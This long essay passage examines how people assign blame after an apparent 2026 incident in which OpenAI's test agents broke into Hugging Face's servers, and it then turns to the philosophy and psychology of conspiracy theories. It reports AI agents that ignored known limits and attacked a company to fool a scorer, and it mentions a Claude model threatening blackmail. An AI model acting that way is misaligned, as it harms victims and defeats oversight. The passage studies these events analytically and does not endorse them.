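*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out the path model of blame, a much-cited account of these judgements. In this model, an observer considers a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

The observer first notices an event that breaks a norm, which is quick and easy. Few people would dispute that the break-in did so, because breaking into another company's servers is wrong whoever does it. People who thought the attack was a publicity stunt saw lying as the violation instead.

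Next, the observer looks for an agent, meaning a person or group, that caused the event. If there is none, as after a storm, people may feel angry or worried but they don't blame anyone. The agent must also be able to understand norms and change its behaviour to fit them, which is why people don't blame infants. OpenAI clearly qualifies. The AI agents may qualify in part, since many of them recognised the limits of their assignment but hardly any kept to them. Malle and colleagues allow for partial cases, such as a 12-year-old murderer. An observer who decides that an AI agent does not qualify at all will treat it like the failed brakes and look for someone to blame among the people who built or used it.

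The model then splits into two paths, depending on whether the agent brought about the event intentionally. If it did, the observer considers its reasons. Self-defence or a greater good reduces blame, while selfish aims increase it. The AI agents' notes read like plans, so an observer who accepts the AIs as agents will probably see the attack as intentional. Their main aim was to fool a scorer, which would not justify the attack.

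If the event was unintentional, the observer blames the agent only after judging that the agent should have prevented it and could have. Preventing it would have required foreseeing it and being physically able to stop it.

OpenAI did not intend the break-in, so it belongs on the unintentional path. The company's duty to prevent such an event is hard to deny, because it made the agents and chose to run them. Whether it could have prevented the break-in is more debatable and depends on how much weight the observer gives to the warnings in May and June. Those warnings matter because loss of control excuses a company only if it had no earlier chance to act.

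OpenAI also deliberately reduced its safeguards for the test, and its staff decided to continue after the June alarm. An observer who judges one of those decisions, rather than the break-in itself, is on the intentional path and will ask about reasons. OpenAI said it reduced the safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and many people would accept that as a precaution. An observer who suspects that the company was really trying to get ahead of its competitors will blame it more. Distrust can thus lead to blame by the unintentional path if the observer doubts OpenAI's ability, or by the intentional path if the observer doubts its benevolence.

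There is good evidence for parts of the model, especially the claim that people blame intentional harm more than unintentional harm. The evidence for the unintentional path is weaker. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009), only ratings of how far a person had caused the harm predicted how much people blamed that person, but ratings of whether the person could have foreseen or controlled it did not. The order of the steps is also disputed. Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that judgements of blame and cause may influence each other. Someone who already dislikes OpenAI might blame it first and look for a preventable mistake afterwards. Malle and colleagues think a social rule limits this. People can say that an act is just wrong without giving reasons, but if they say that a person deserves blame, others expect them to explain why.

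The June alarm gives OpenAI's critics a persuasive explanation of the July attack. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found that people rated someone with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of an outcome than someone who acted identically without it. Participants could think of more ways the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. Anyone who knows about the alarm can easily imagine OpenAI stopping its tests that day, even though stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack.

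### When the AI chooses the method

In March 2026, Carro and Lagnado reported five experiments with adults in Britain and the United States. All five used versions of the same story, in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame. They also rated how far each party could have foreseen the losses.

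In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user, Henry Brown, had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. They gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and Brown 45. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. These are the average ratings for blame:

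| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells the AI to hack the bank | 47 | 87 |
| A user asks the AI for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells a person to hack the bank | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks a person for money, and the person chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

Participants mostly blamed the user when he ordered the crime, and mostly blamed the AI when it chose the crime as a means to an innocent goal. Blame did not measurably change when the AI also chose the goal, which was to gain power and influence, although people who worry about loss of control usually see a large difference between a machine that takes a criminal shortcut and one that seeks power. In the power-seeking version, Brown had only told the AI about his political plans, but participants still put his blame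 at 49.

Participants judged people more harshly than machines for the same decision. They gave a person who chose to hack a score of 94, and an AI that did the same a score of 74. This fits the idea that people see an AI as only partly able to follow norms, although Carro and Lagnado did not test that explanation. They suggest that people see an AI as having less autonomy than a human, who can refuse an order.

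The fourth experiment is the most relevant to OpenAI because it added the company that developed the AI. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer and the AI as causing the losses to a similar degree, although the developer was much further from the harm. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had run the tests, discovered that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants did not blame the developer significantly more in one version than in the other.

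The comparison doesn't rule out that an AI's independence takes some blame away from its maker, because the two versions also differed in what the developer had done wrong. Releasing a system known to be dangerous seems worse than failing to test it, and the extra blame for doing so could have hidden an effect of the AI's independence. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the developer's conduct the same and vary only the AI's.

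In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, even though participants could rate everyone as highly as they liked. Describing more parts of the machine apparently reduced the blame placed on its user. Nobody has tested whether a report that describes message boards and cooperating agents in detail would benefit a developer in the same way.

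In July, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and the agents chose a target it had not given them. The second row of the table is therefore the closest match, except that OpenAI's case had no counterpart to Henry Brown to share the blame. The break-in also began as a safety test, and Carro and Lagnado warn that people might judge differently if they knew an instruction was part of such a test.

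### Does the wording matter?

Critics of the AI industry often complain about language that describes software as if it were a person. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' minds. They gave 718 American adults articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in versions with and without such language. For example, some people read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible in short stories about harm, such as one in which a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies.

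Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data support one hypothesis over another. For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect on any of the three rankings. For the articles about language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI's.

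Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one about an experiment in which a Claude model threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. But the evidence modestly favoured no change in how responsible they held developers (Bayes factor 3.3) or users (4.8), so the articles did not seem to make them more lenient towards developers.

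These results come from one sitting, and years of similar headlines could have a larger effect. The stories were also mostly about chatbots that gave wrong answers to people who relied on them, which is very different from hundreds of agents attacking a company. People's idea of what an AI is does seem to matter. Carro and Lagnado cite a study by Joo (2024) in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. Changing the verbs in a few articles may not be enough to make readers see more of a mind in an AI.

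### Hiring software and benefit payments

Before AI agents became common, psychologists mostly studied simpler systems that made decisions about people. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that an algorithm had rated women's applications lower, and others that a human resources specialist had. In the main test, with 770 Americans, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced, which statistically accounted for the difference. The effect was smaller in a British sample of about 1,500 people.

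Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold the company responsible, or legally liable, when an algorithm rather than a person had discriminated. This is the best experimental evidence that a machine can protect a company from blame. The protection was weaker when the company had a bad reputation, since participants were more outraged when male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. In 2026, a reputation for putting speed before safety might also weaken it, because it would suggest a motive for carelessness.

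Later work has put the explanation in doubt. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found, in four studies with 1,252 participants, that people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human who had discriminated in the same way. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between laboratories doesn't explain the contradiction. It's not clear which result would apply to an AI agent that writes down its reasons, as the agents in July did, because readers can be outraged by the motive in such notes, and a hiring algorithm doesn't provide one.

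One system's failure can also damage the reputation of others. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 300 people from a nationally representative American sample read a news article about a miscalculation of benefits in Britain, then rated how likely a similar error was in Arkansas on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.8 when algorithms did the work in both places and 4.3 when people did. Participants thought algorithms were more similar to one another than people are. Knowing more about AI did not weaken the effect, but telling participants that the systems differed from one another removed it.

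Longoni and colleagues measured expectations of failure, not blame, but their results suggest that many people would take a break-in by OpenAI's agents as a sign that other companies' agents might do the same. In 2026 they would have been right, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within weeks. A company that wants to avoid guilt by association could explain how its systems differ from OpenAI's, but that is harder after an incident of its own.

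### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

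Early crashes of automated cars fitted this description. After a Tesla driver died in 2016 with Autopilot switched on, rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the press focused on the distracted back-up driver. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) describes both cases and reports five experiments on crashes of this kind.

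Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one far more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, they blamed the human more, by about 17 points out of 100 in the first two experiments. But in the last experiment, in which a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read realistic newspaper articles, the gap was less than 3 points. The finding is real but may be much weaker among the general public than the earlier experiments suggested.

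Later studies have not all agreed. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the system more than the human (Franklin and colleagues, 2021; Mei and colleagues, 2025). They also cite Stuart and Kneer (2021), who found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. Whether the human or the machine gets more blame evidently depends on the setting and what each did.

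Nobody at OpenAI was watching the attack in July, so no operator was at hand. Awad and Levine's results suggest that people put more blame on the machine and its maker in that situation. The car and its maker scored an average of 60 on a combined measure of blame and causal responsibility when the machine was driving and a human was supposed to intervene, and 76 when the car was fully automated with no human in it. Awad and Levine combined the ratings of the car and the company, so these figures do not show how people would divide the blame between OpenAI and its agents.

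The staff on call who let the June test continue were the people closest to the break-in. They had the authority to stop it, so they don't fit Elish's description of an operator with little control. But they would become a moral crumple zone if OpenAI blamed them for a decision that its procedures or deadlines had made almost inevitable. In Anthropic's incidents, the crumple zone could have been whoever left the internet connection open. That person's error alone would not have fully explained the incidents, as Anthropic recognised in September when it described its model's behaviour as reckless.

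The idea fits better when a customer uses an AI agent that asks for permission before risky steps. After dozens of requests, many people will click "allow" without reading. If a step approved this way leads to a disaster, the company can blame the customer, as the nearest human, for allowing it.

### Does "going rogue" let the company off?

Many news reports described OpenAI's agents as having gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute and the writer Johannes Klingebiel object that such language shifts attention from the company to the machine. Others reply that OpenAI did lose control of its agents and is also responsible for what they did. Platformer, for example, listed OpenAI's failures while arguing against the marketing theory.

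The experiments suggest that the word "rogue" does little to shift blame away from developers. Hou and colleagues varied the kind of language that critics dislike, including sentences that presented an AI as acting by itself rather than as a tool that people use, and found no sign that readers held developers less responsible. They did not test "rogue", which is more dramatic than anything in their neutral articles, but even the articles about catastrophic risks do not seem to have made readers blame developers less.

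"Rogue" also means that the AI did something nobody had told it to do. In Carro and Lagnado's second experiment, blame for the AI rose by 26 points and blame for the user fell by 37 when the AI chose the crime by itself. If somebody had ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, calling them rogue would have protected a guilty person. The transcripts contain no sign of such an order, so the word appears to be accurate, and it would be odd to avoid it because of its effect on readers.

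The critics have a stronger case about what news reports leave out. All participants in Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment read about the developer's failure and then had to rate the developer. Someone who sees only a headline about rogue AI may never learn that OpenAI had reduced its safeguards or that an alarm had gone off in June, and people cannot blame a company for a lapse they have not heard of. Bigman and colleagues' results also give the critics some support, since people held a company less responsible when an algorithm had done the harm. But that comparison was between an algorithm and an employee, so it does not show that describing the same algorithm differently would have made the company look worse.

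The reply seems right that people can blame both the machine and its maker, but the critics may well be right that many readers hear only about the machine. Mentioning the June alarm in the first paragraph would probably do more to correct this than replacing "rogue" with a more neutral word. Researchers could test this by giving people four versions of a report on the break-in, with and without "rogue" and with and without the alarm, and asking how much they blame OpenAI.

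### Where the blame is likely to go

People will probably put most of the blame on a user who ordered the harm, and much less on one who made an innocent request. This pattern is the clearest result in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, so people may see an incident very differently once investigators publish the prompt. A user who approved the agent's actions without understanding them may also get more blame than they deserve, as in a moral crumple zone.

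People will probably blame the AI more if it chose a harmful method that nobody had asked for, especially if its own notes show that it had registered a rule against that method. Whether it was seeking power or merely taking a shortcut will probably matter less. It is unclear, however, what people mean by blaming a machine. Awad and Levine point out that they may be blaming the company, or may only mean that the machine caused the harm, as a forest fire is to blame for driving people from their homes.

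People will probably blame the company most if it received a warning and did not act on it, because they can then easily imagine how it could have prevented the harm. A reputation for recklessness is likely to add to the blame by suggesting a bad motive. The company is also likely to get more of the blame when there is no user or operator to share it, as in July.

None of these experiments included a regulator, so any prediction about one has to come from the path model. Under that model, people would blame a regulator if they thought it had both the duty and the power to prevent the incident. Many Americans seem ready to accept that it had the duty, since most already think the government has done too little to regulate AI. It is easier to believe that it had the power after several companies have had similar incidents, because one firm's carelessness no longer explains them all. An agency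 with no legal power to inspect AI companies' internal tests could fairly say it had no way to prevent the incidents, and blame might then move to the legislators who had not given it that power.

This implies that people will blame OpenAI and its agents a lot for the Hugging Face break-in, and any individual only a little. If blaming the machine doesn't reduce the blame on its maker, a survey should find that people who strongly blame the agents blame OpenAI about as much as everyone else does.

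## Conspiracy theories and warranted suspicion

People who blame OpenAI or its agents for the July break-in have accepted that the agents carried it out without orders. Others suspect that a group of people arranged the attack or is lying about it. Such suspicions are usually called "conspiracy theories", which suggests that they are foolish. But people do sometimes plot in secret, and outsiders have some reason to doubt a company that holds most of the evidence about its own accident. Philosophers disagree about how seriously to take such theories before looking at the evidence, while psychologists have mostly asked why people believe them.

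### What counts as a conspiracy theory

*Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that attributes an event to the actions of a relatively small group of people working in secret. A theory that meets this definition may be true or false. The standard account of the attacks of 11 September 2001 meets it, since al-Qaeda planned them in secret.

In *Conspiracy Theories*, Cassam (2023) objects that the neutral definition turns anyone who knows some history into a conspiracy theorist. He favours a critical definition, on which conspiracy theories are speculative, contrary to received wisdom, extravagantly complicated, mostly the work of amateurs, and immune to counter-evidence. On this definition, people who think the American government arranged the September 11 attacks are conspiracy theorists, but the members of the official commission that blamed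 al-Qaeda are not.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* describes a third approach, from David Coady, who counts an explanation as a conspiracy theory if it opposes the official one at the time. A theory's status can therefore change when the official account does. The idea that criminals had sent the agents contradicted no official account when Hugging Face first reported the break-in, but it did after OpenAI's admission.

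The neutral definition suits AI incidents best because it lets people ask whether a theory is true before they decide whether it is foolish. It covers hidden plots and staged publicity stunts, since a stunt would need several people to keep a secret. It doesn't cover negligence, although it would cover a secret agreement to hide negligence. Oddly, if AI agents can be conspirators, it also makes OpenAI's own account of the break-in a conspiracy theory. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith says a conspiracy requires a group of conspirators, secrecy and a shared goal, and the agents in July worked together and told no human. Keeley's definition excludes OpenAI's account only because it requires the conspirators to be persons.

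### Suspect as a class, or one at a time

In 2010, Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two sides of the philosophical dispute over conspiracy theories. As Dentith and Tsapos recount, generalists think one can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular theories, and particularists deny this.

Cassam argues for a form of generalism. Conspiracy theorists rely on circumstantial clues because they lack documents or confessions, and most have no special means of finding out what happened. They also tend to treat missing evidence as a sign of a cover-up and contrary evidence as a false trail. A theory with all these features is unlikely to be true, so Cassam thinks people may regard it with suspicion from the start, though they can still go on to examine it. He also objects that many conspiracy theories are political propaganda. He sees no point in weighing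 the merits of the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery alleging a Jewish plot to rule the world, because it was never a serious attempt to explain anything.

Particularists answer that history contains many real conspiracies. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (Dentith, 2022) mentions the Moscow show trials, the Iran-Contra affair and the US Atomic Energy Commission's concealment of the harm done by radioactive fallout in the 1950s. Dentith argues that people who dismiss conspiracy theories as a class may ignore powerful people who really are conspiring. Particularism seems to be the majority view among philosophers. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) describes it as dominant, even though the paper argues for suspicion.

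*Genuine Generalism* (Thorpe and Kallestrup) argues that the usual dispute about conspiracy theories is merely verbal, because each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory". If the term already implies poor evidence, conspiracy theories are suspect by definition. Dentith (2026) makes a related complaint about generalists who retreat to a mild claim, such as that many conspiracy theories turn out to be false. That claim may well be correct, but it cannot justify dismissing a theory without examining it.

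### Keeley's argument

Generalists often rely on an argument of Keeley's about how conspiracy theories grow. It has five steps:

1. Hardly anyone can check public events at first hand, so people rely on the press, government agencies and other institutions that investigate and publish.
2. When these institutions look into an event and report no conspiracy, someone who believes in one has to explain why.
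3. The usual explanation is that the investigators have joined the conspiracy, so each new inquiry adds to the number of people who must be lying.
4. Secrets are harder to keep when more people share them, so the theory becomes less believable as it grows.
5. A believer who distrusts enough institutions no longer has grounds for believing anything about public life.

Keeley concludes that belief in such a theory eventually requires more scepticism than is reasonable. His main example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people. Some people suspected that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms had known about the plan, bungled its attempt to stop it and covered this up. At first the theory required only a few agents and their superiors to be involved. When the FBI investigated and reported no cover-up, believers had to include the FBI in the conspiracy,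 and then the journalists who had failed to expose it.

Keeley's conclusion is more modest than generalists sometimes suggest. He doesn't claim that a theory of this kind must be false, and he doubts that any definition can separate good conspiracy theories from bad ones. He also defends conspiracy theorists against the charge that nothing could refute their theories, because someone investigating a conspiracy has to expect false trails, while scientists can expect their subject matter not to mislead them. Dentith counts him as an ally for these reasons.

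The more people know a secret, the less likely it is to stay secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. With n people, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten people, 37% for 100, and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and they depend as much on the assumed 1% as on the number of people. If the chance per person were 0.1%, a secret shared by 1,000 people would also have a 37% chance of lasting the year.

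Lee Basham, a particularist, disputes the assumption that people leak independently. He argues that highly placed conspirators are better at controlling information and at buying off or discrediting anyone who talks, which would lower everybody's chance of leaking at once. Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility" helps settle individual cases. A conspiracy is defectible if a member has much to gain and little to lose by exposing it, so continued silence is more surprising when a conspiracy is defectible. Dentith adds that these incentives can change, for example when a new government takes office.

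Other critics think a conspiracy need not grow as Keeley describes. Steve Clarke argues that a believer can usually suspect particular people on particular issues without distrusting whole institutions. Dentith notes that only a few members of an institution need to take part. Investigators may also have been deceived, in which case they aren't part of the plot. The outside investigators of the July break-in worked from transcripts that OpenAI had chosen, so somebody who thinks OpenAI doctored the transcripts doesn't have to accuse the investigators of lying.

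Basham's most basic objection is to relying on institutions at all. To judge whether a conspiracy theory is plausible, people need to know how often their institutions conspire, but they cannot know this without first judging particular theories. He recommends suspending judgement on any theory without internal faults such as contradictions. This seems too cautious, because courts, leaks and rival newspapers have exposed many conspiracies, and these cases give at least a rough idea of what organisations can hide and for how long. Keeley and Coady both think conspiracy theories deserve more credence in undemocratic societies, where fewer people are free to expose a plot.

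Despite these objections, a narrower form of Keeley's argument holds. It works well against theories that require many separate organisations to know the truth and stay silent, but has little force against those that require only a few colleagues to keep a secret. After an AI incident, it gives strong reason to doubt that the company, the victim and the police staged the event together, but very little reason to doubt that the company left an embarrassing detail out of its report.

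### Watergate and Sandy Hook

The Watergate scandal shows that a true conspiracy theory can at first look like an unwarranted one. In June 1972, burglars broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington, and President Nixon's staff hid the White House's connection with them. Keeley admits that the Watergate theory had all five features he lists for the unwarranted theories that concern him. It contradicted an official account, assumed sinister intentions, connected seemingly unrelated events, concerned a well-guarded secret, and relied on "errant data", meaning facts that the official account contradicted or could not explain.

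Cassam replies that the Watergate theory was never amateurish, because professional journalists uncovered the scandal with the help of a well-placed source. But an ordinary reader in 1972 had no access to that source, and Dentith suspects that many journalists long thought the story was a badly supported conspiracy theory. A particularist would have told the reader to judge the theory by the evidence, which is sound advice but would not have helped much, because the reader had almost no evidence.

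Clarke offers a test that readers can apply as a story develops. A good conspiracy theory predicts new facts that investigators then find, while a bad one has to be changed constantly to protect it from their findings. The Watergate theory led reporters to further discoveries about the people involved. Clarke contrasts it with the theory that Elvis Presley faked his death, which made no successful predictions, such as that his relatives would behave oddly.

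The theory that somebody staged the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut is baseless. A generalist can dismiss it immediately. A particularist such as Dentith can also be suspicious immediately, because people make the same claim after every mass shooting and the earlier claims were unfounded. Dentith calls this a weak suspicion, which justifies setting a theory aside but doesn't show that it is false. A strong suspicion requires somebody to have investigated the theory. A theory can also attract weak suspicion if it has survived for years without new evidence, is fantastical, or describes a conspiracy that somebody would almost certainly have exposed.

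Both sides therefore eventually judge both cases correctly, and they differ mainly about the period before anyone has investigated, when a mistake in either direction can do harm. Treating the Watergate theory as worthless would have protected the president, while treating the Sandy Hook theory as an open question exposed bereaved parents to accusations of fraud. Juha Räikkä argues that the moral harm of a conspiracy theory depends partly on whether it accuses private individuals or public figures, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

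The category "conspiracy theories" is probably too broad to be useful. Organisations often hide embarrassing facts about their products but rarely stage crimes against their business partners, so an accusation of concealment should start with a higher probability than an accusation of a staged crime. Noordhof (2025) defends a similar view in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, that conspiracy theories are suspect only if they have certain features. Dentith would add that people usually set the starting probability too low because they underestimate how often conspiracies have happened.

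### Suspicion without belief

Suspicion is warranted when the evidence and the source's record justify doubting an official account. Warranted suspicion is much easier to establish than a conspiracy. OpenAI missed weeks of warning signs and has not published the exact prompt it gave its agents. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its own incidents. These facts justify doubting that a company's early account of an incident is complete and correct, but they don't suggest a conspiracy.

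How suspicious people should be also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. The Blog of the APA's *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020) compares suspicion with a smoke detector, which people set to give some false alarms because missing a fire is worse. Suppose that missing a real cover-up would do 20 times as much harm as investigating an imaginary one. An investigation is then worthwhile if the probability of a cover-up is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI is hiding something important should therefore want an investigation, while still thinking that it probably isn't. It would be a mistake for that person to treat the 10% as proof, or for a company to call every request for evidence a conspiracy theory.

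Errant data are also weaker evidence of a conspiracy than they seem. The agents did far less damage at Hugging Face than their access allowed, and someone who believes the incident was a publicity stunt could cite that as evidence. But Keeley points out that even the best theory won't fit all the data, because some of the data are wrong. Coady and Dentith add that conspiracy theories have errant data of their own. The stunt theory, for example, has to account for Hugging Face's report to law enforcement.

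### Why people look for hidden plots

Keeley suspected that the trouble often lies with the theorists, who don't recognise when to stop looking for hidden causes. Psychologists have several explanations for why people start looking. In 2017, Karen Douglas, Robbie Sutton and Aleksandra Cichocka proposed that conspiracy theories appeal to people with three kinds of unmet need: epistemic (knowledge and certainty), existential (safety and control) and social (a good opinion of oneself and one's group).

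The three of them later joined the team behind the largest test of this idea. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants. Conspiracy belief correlated at 0.14 with epistemic motives and 0.16 with both existential and social motives, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one thing predicts the other perfectly. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means that about 55% of people in the needier half of the population are also in the more conspiracy-minded half, compared with 45% of everyone else. The results varied considerably between studies and were weaker in experiments than in surveys, although experiments provide better evidence that the needs cause the beliefs.

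A popular hypothesis is that people who feel powerless turn to conspiracy theories because they find it comforting to think somebody is in charge, even somebody wicked. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* reports six online experiments in which some participants recalled times when they had felt out of control. These participants were no more likely to believe conspiracy theories than those who recalled something neutral or nothing at all, and the combined data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Recalling an old experience is a rather weak way to make someone feel powerless, so these experiments don't rule out an effect of real events. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, followed 55,269 New Zealanders from 2019 to 2022. People whose needs for control, belonging, meaning and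 self-esteem were less satisfied tended to have stronger conspiracy beliefs, but changes in how well a person's needs were satisfied had only small effects on that person's beliefs.

Anger may explain belief in conspiracies better than helplessness does. *Free from conspiracies* reports a study in which people who thought their society was freer were less inclined to believe in conspiracies. Political anger partly accounted for this link, but a feeling of lacking control did not. This explanation fits AI incidents fairly well, since many people were already angry at AI companies.

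People who believe conspiracy theories may also be quicker to see intention behind events. Brotherton and French (2015) reported three studies in *Intention Seekers*. In two, participants who interpreted ambiguous actions as deliberate were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. In two, believers were also more likely to attribute human qualities to things that aren't human. Brotherton and French expected the tendency to see intention to explain this second link, but it did not. Later results have been mixed. According to *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, some researchers found that conspiracy beliefs were correlated with a tendency to attribute agency to objects, but not with a general bias towards seeing intention. These results are all correlations, so they don't show whether seeing intention leads people to believe conspiracy theories.

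### Large events and large causes

Many people feel that a large event must have a large cause, so they find it hard to accept that one man with a rifle could kill President Kennedy and change history. Psychologists call this tendency proportionality bias. In an experiment published in 2007, Patrick Leman and Marco Cinnirella gave participants different versions of a story about an attempt to assassinate the president of an invented country. Participants thought a conspiracy was more likely when the president died than when he survived. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Eric van Dijk reported a similar effect in 2014, but mainly among participants who took the perspective of the people the event had harmed.

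Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques argued in 1979 that this inference can be sound. If plotters are more likely to succeed than a lone gunman, then a successful assassination is evidence of a plot. Suppose, for illustration, that plotters succeed 60% of the time and lone gunmen 20% of the time, and that one attempt in ten involves a plot. A success is three times as likely if there was a plot, so it raises the odds of a plot from 1:9 to 1:3, and the probability from 10% to 25%. A failure lowers the probability to about 5%. A rational reader would therefore think a plot almost five times as likely when the president died as when he survived.

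Researchers can separate bias from sound inference by making the outcome depend on luck. If two gunmen fire identical shots and one victim dies only because an ambulance has a flat tyre, the death is no evidence of whether that gunman had help. People who suspect a plot more strongly when the victim dies are making an error. An experiment that varies the outcome without making it depend on luck cannot show that its participants reasoned badly.

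People prone to conspiracy theories may at first judge an event much as others do. In *Beliefs in conspiracy theories and the need for cognitive closure*, Leman and Cinnirella asked 86 participants to rate three times how likely it was that a conspiracy explained an invented event. Strong and weak believers in real-world conspiracy theories began with similar ratings. Only the weak believers then changed their ratings, which ended lower than those of the strong believers. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a poll on the first day would miss a division that appears as more evidence comes out.

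### How closely distrust and conspiracy belief go together

Low trust in institutions predicts conspiracy belief better than the unmet needs do, although the strength of the link varies widely between studies. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies, found small to moderate correlations between political trust and several outcomes, including belief in conspiracy theories. Some individual studies have found much larger correlations.

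The table below shows correlations from three studies. The Belgian and French figures come from *Looking for Ties with Secret Agendas During the Pandemic*, and the three-country figure from *Paranoid beliefs and conspiracy mentality are associated with different forms of mistrust*. Both studies measured conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by conspiracies. The Slovak figure comes from Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025), a longitudinal study of how conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 relate to institutional distrust and financial insecurity. The last column is again calculated by assuming that both traits follow a bell curve. It would show 50% if they were unrelated.

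| Trust in | Where | Correlation | Share of the less trusting half who are in the more conspiracy-minded half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political institutions | Belgium | −0.57 | 69% |
| Political institutions | France | −0.58 | 70% |
| Scientific and medical institutions | Belgium | −0.43 | 64% |
| Medical staff | Belgium | −0.08 | 53% |
| Political institutions | Three countries | −0.34 | 61% |
| Various institutions | Slovakia | −0.79 | 79% |

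The Slovak correlation is probably so high for two reasons. First, it is between people's stable levels of trust and belief over three surveys, which removes temporary fluctuations that weaken the correlation in a single survey. Second, respondents were asked about their trust in bodies such as the health ministry and then about theories that implied these bodies were lying, so some of the correlation comes from measuring nearly the same thing twice. Other studies have a similar overlap, since suspicion of powerful people is part of what conspiracy mentality means.

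The figures for medical staff show that people inclined to see conspiracies don't distrust everyone. Thielmann's *On the interplay of (dis)trust, conspiracy beliefs, and populism* reviews research in which such people were less likely to trust powerful sources, such as governments and the mainstream media, but no less likely to trust sources with little power. After an AI incident, they may therefore doubt a company's chief executive but believe an engineer at the victim's firm.

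### Which comes first?

Distrust could lead people to believe conspiracy theories, believing them could make people distrustful, or something else could cause both. Adamus and colleagues surveyed 925 Slovak adults in October 2021, the summer of 2022 and the spring of 2023. In their main analysis, lower trust in one survey predicted stronger conspiracy beliefs in the next, and vice versa. But this analysis partly compares different people, and a lifelong cynic will score low on trust and high on conspiracy belief in every survey without either causing the other.

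The team therefore ran a second analysis to test whether a departure from a person's own usual level of trust or conspiracy belief predicted a later change in the other. Lower trust in the first survey predicted stronger conspiracy beliefs in the second. That effect did not recur between the second and third surveys, when a rise in conspiracy belief instead predicted a fall in trust. The direction was inconsistent, and Adamus and colleagues think stable differences between people may explain much of the result from their main analysis.

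Experiments show that conspiracy theories can reduce trust. Thielmann describes one by Kim and Cao (2016) in which participants watched a 15-minute video claiming that NASA had faked the moon landing. They trusted the government less than before, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. In another experiment, by Jolley and Douglas, conspiracy theories about governments did not significantly change trust in institutions. Thielmann concludes that low trust and conspiracy belief influence each other, but that there is better evidence for low trust leading to conspiracy belief. The Slovak results suggest that even this evidence is weaker than it looks.

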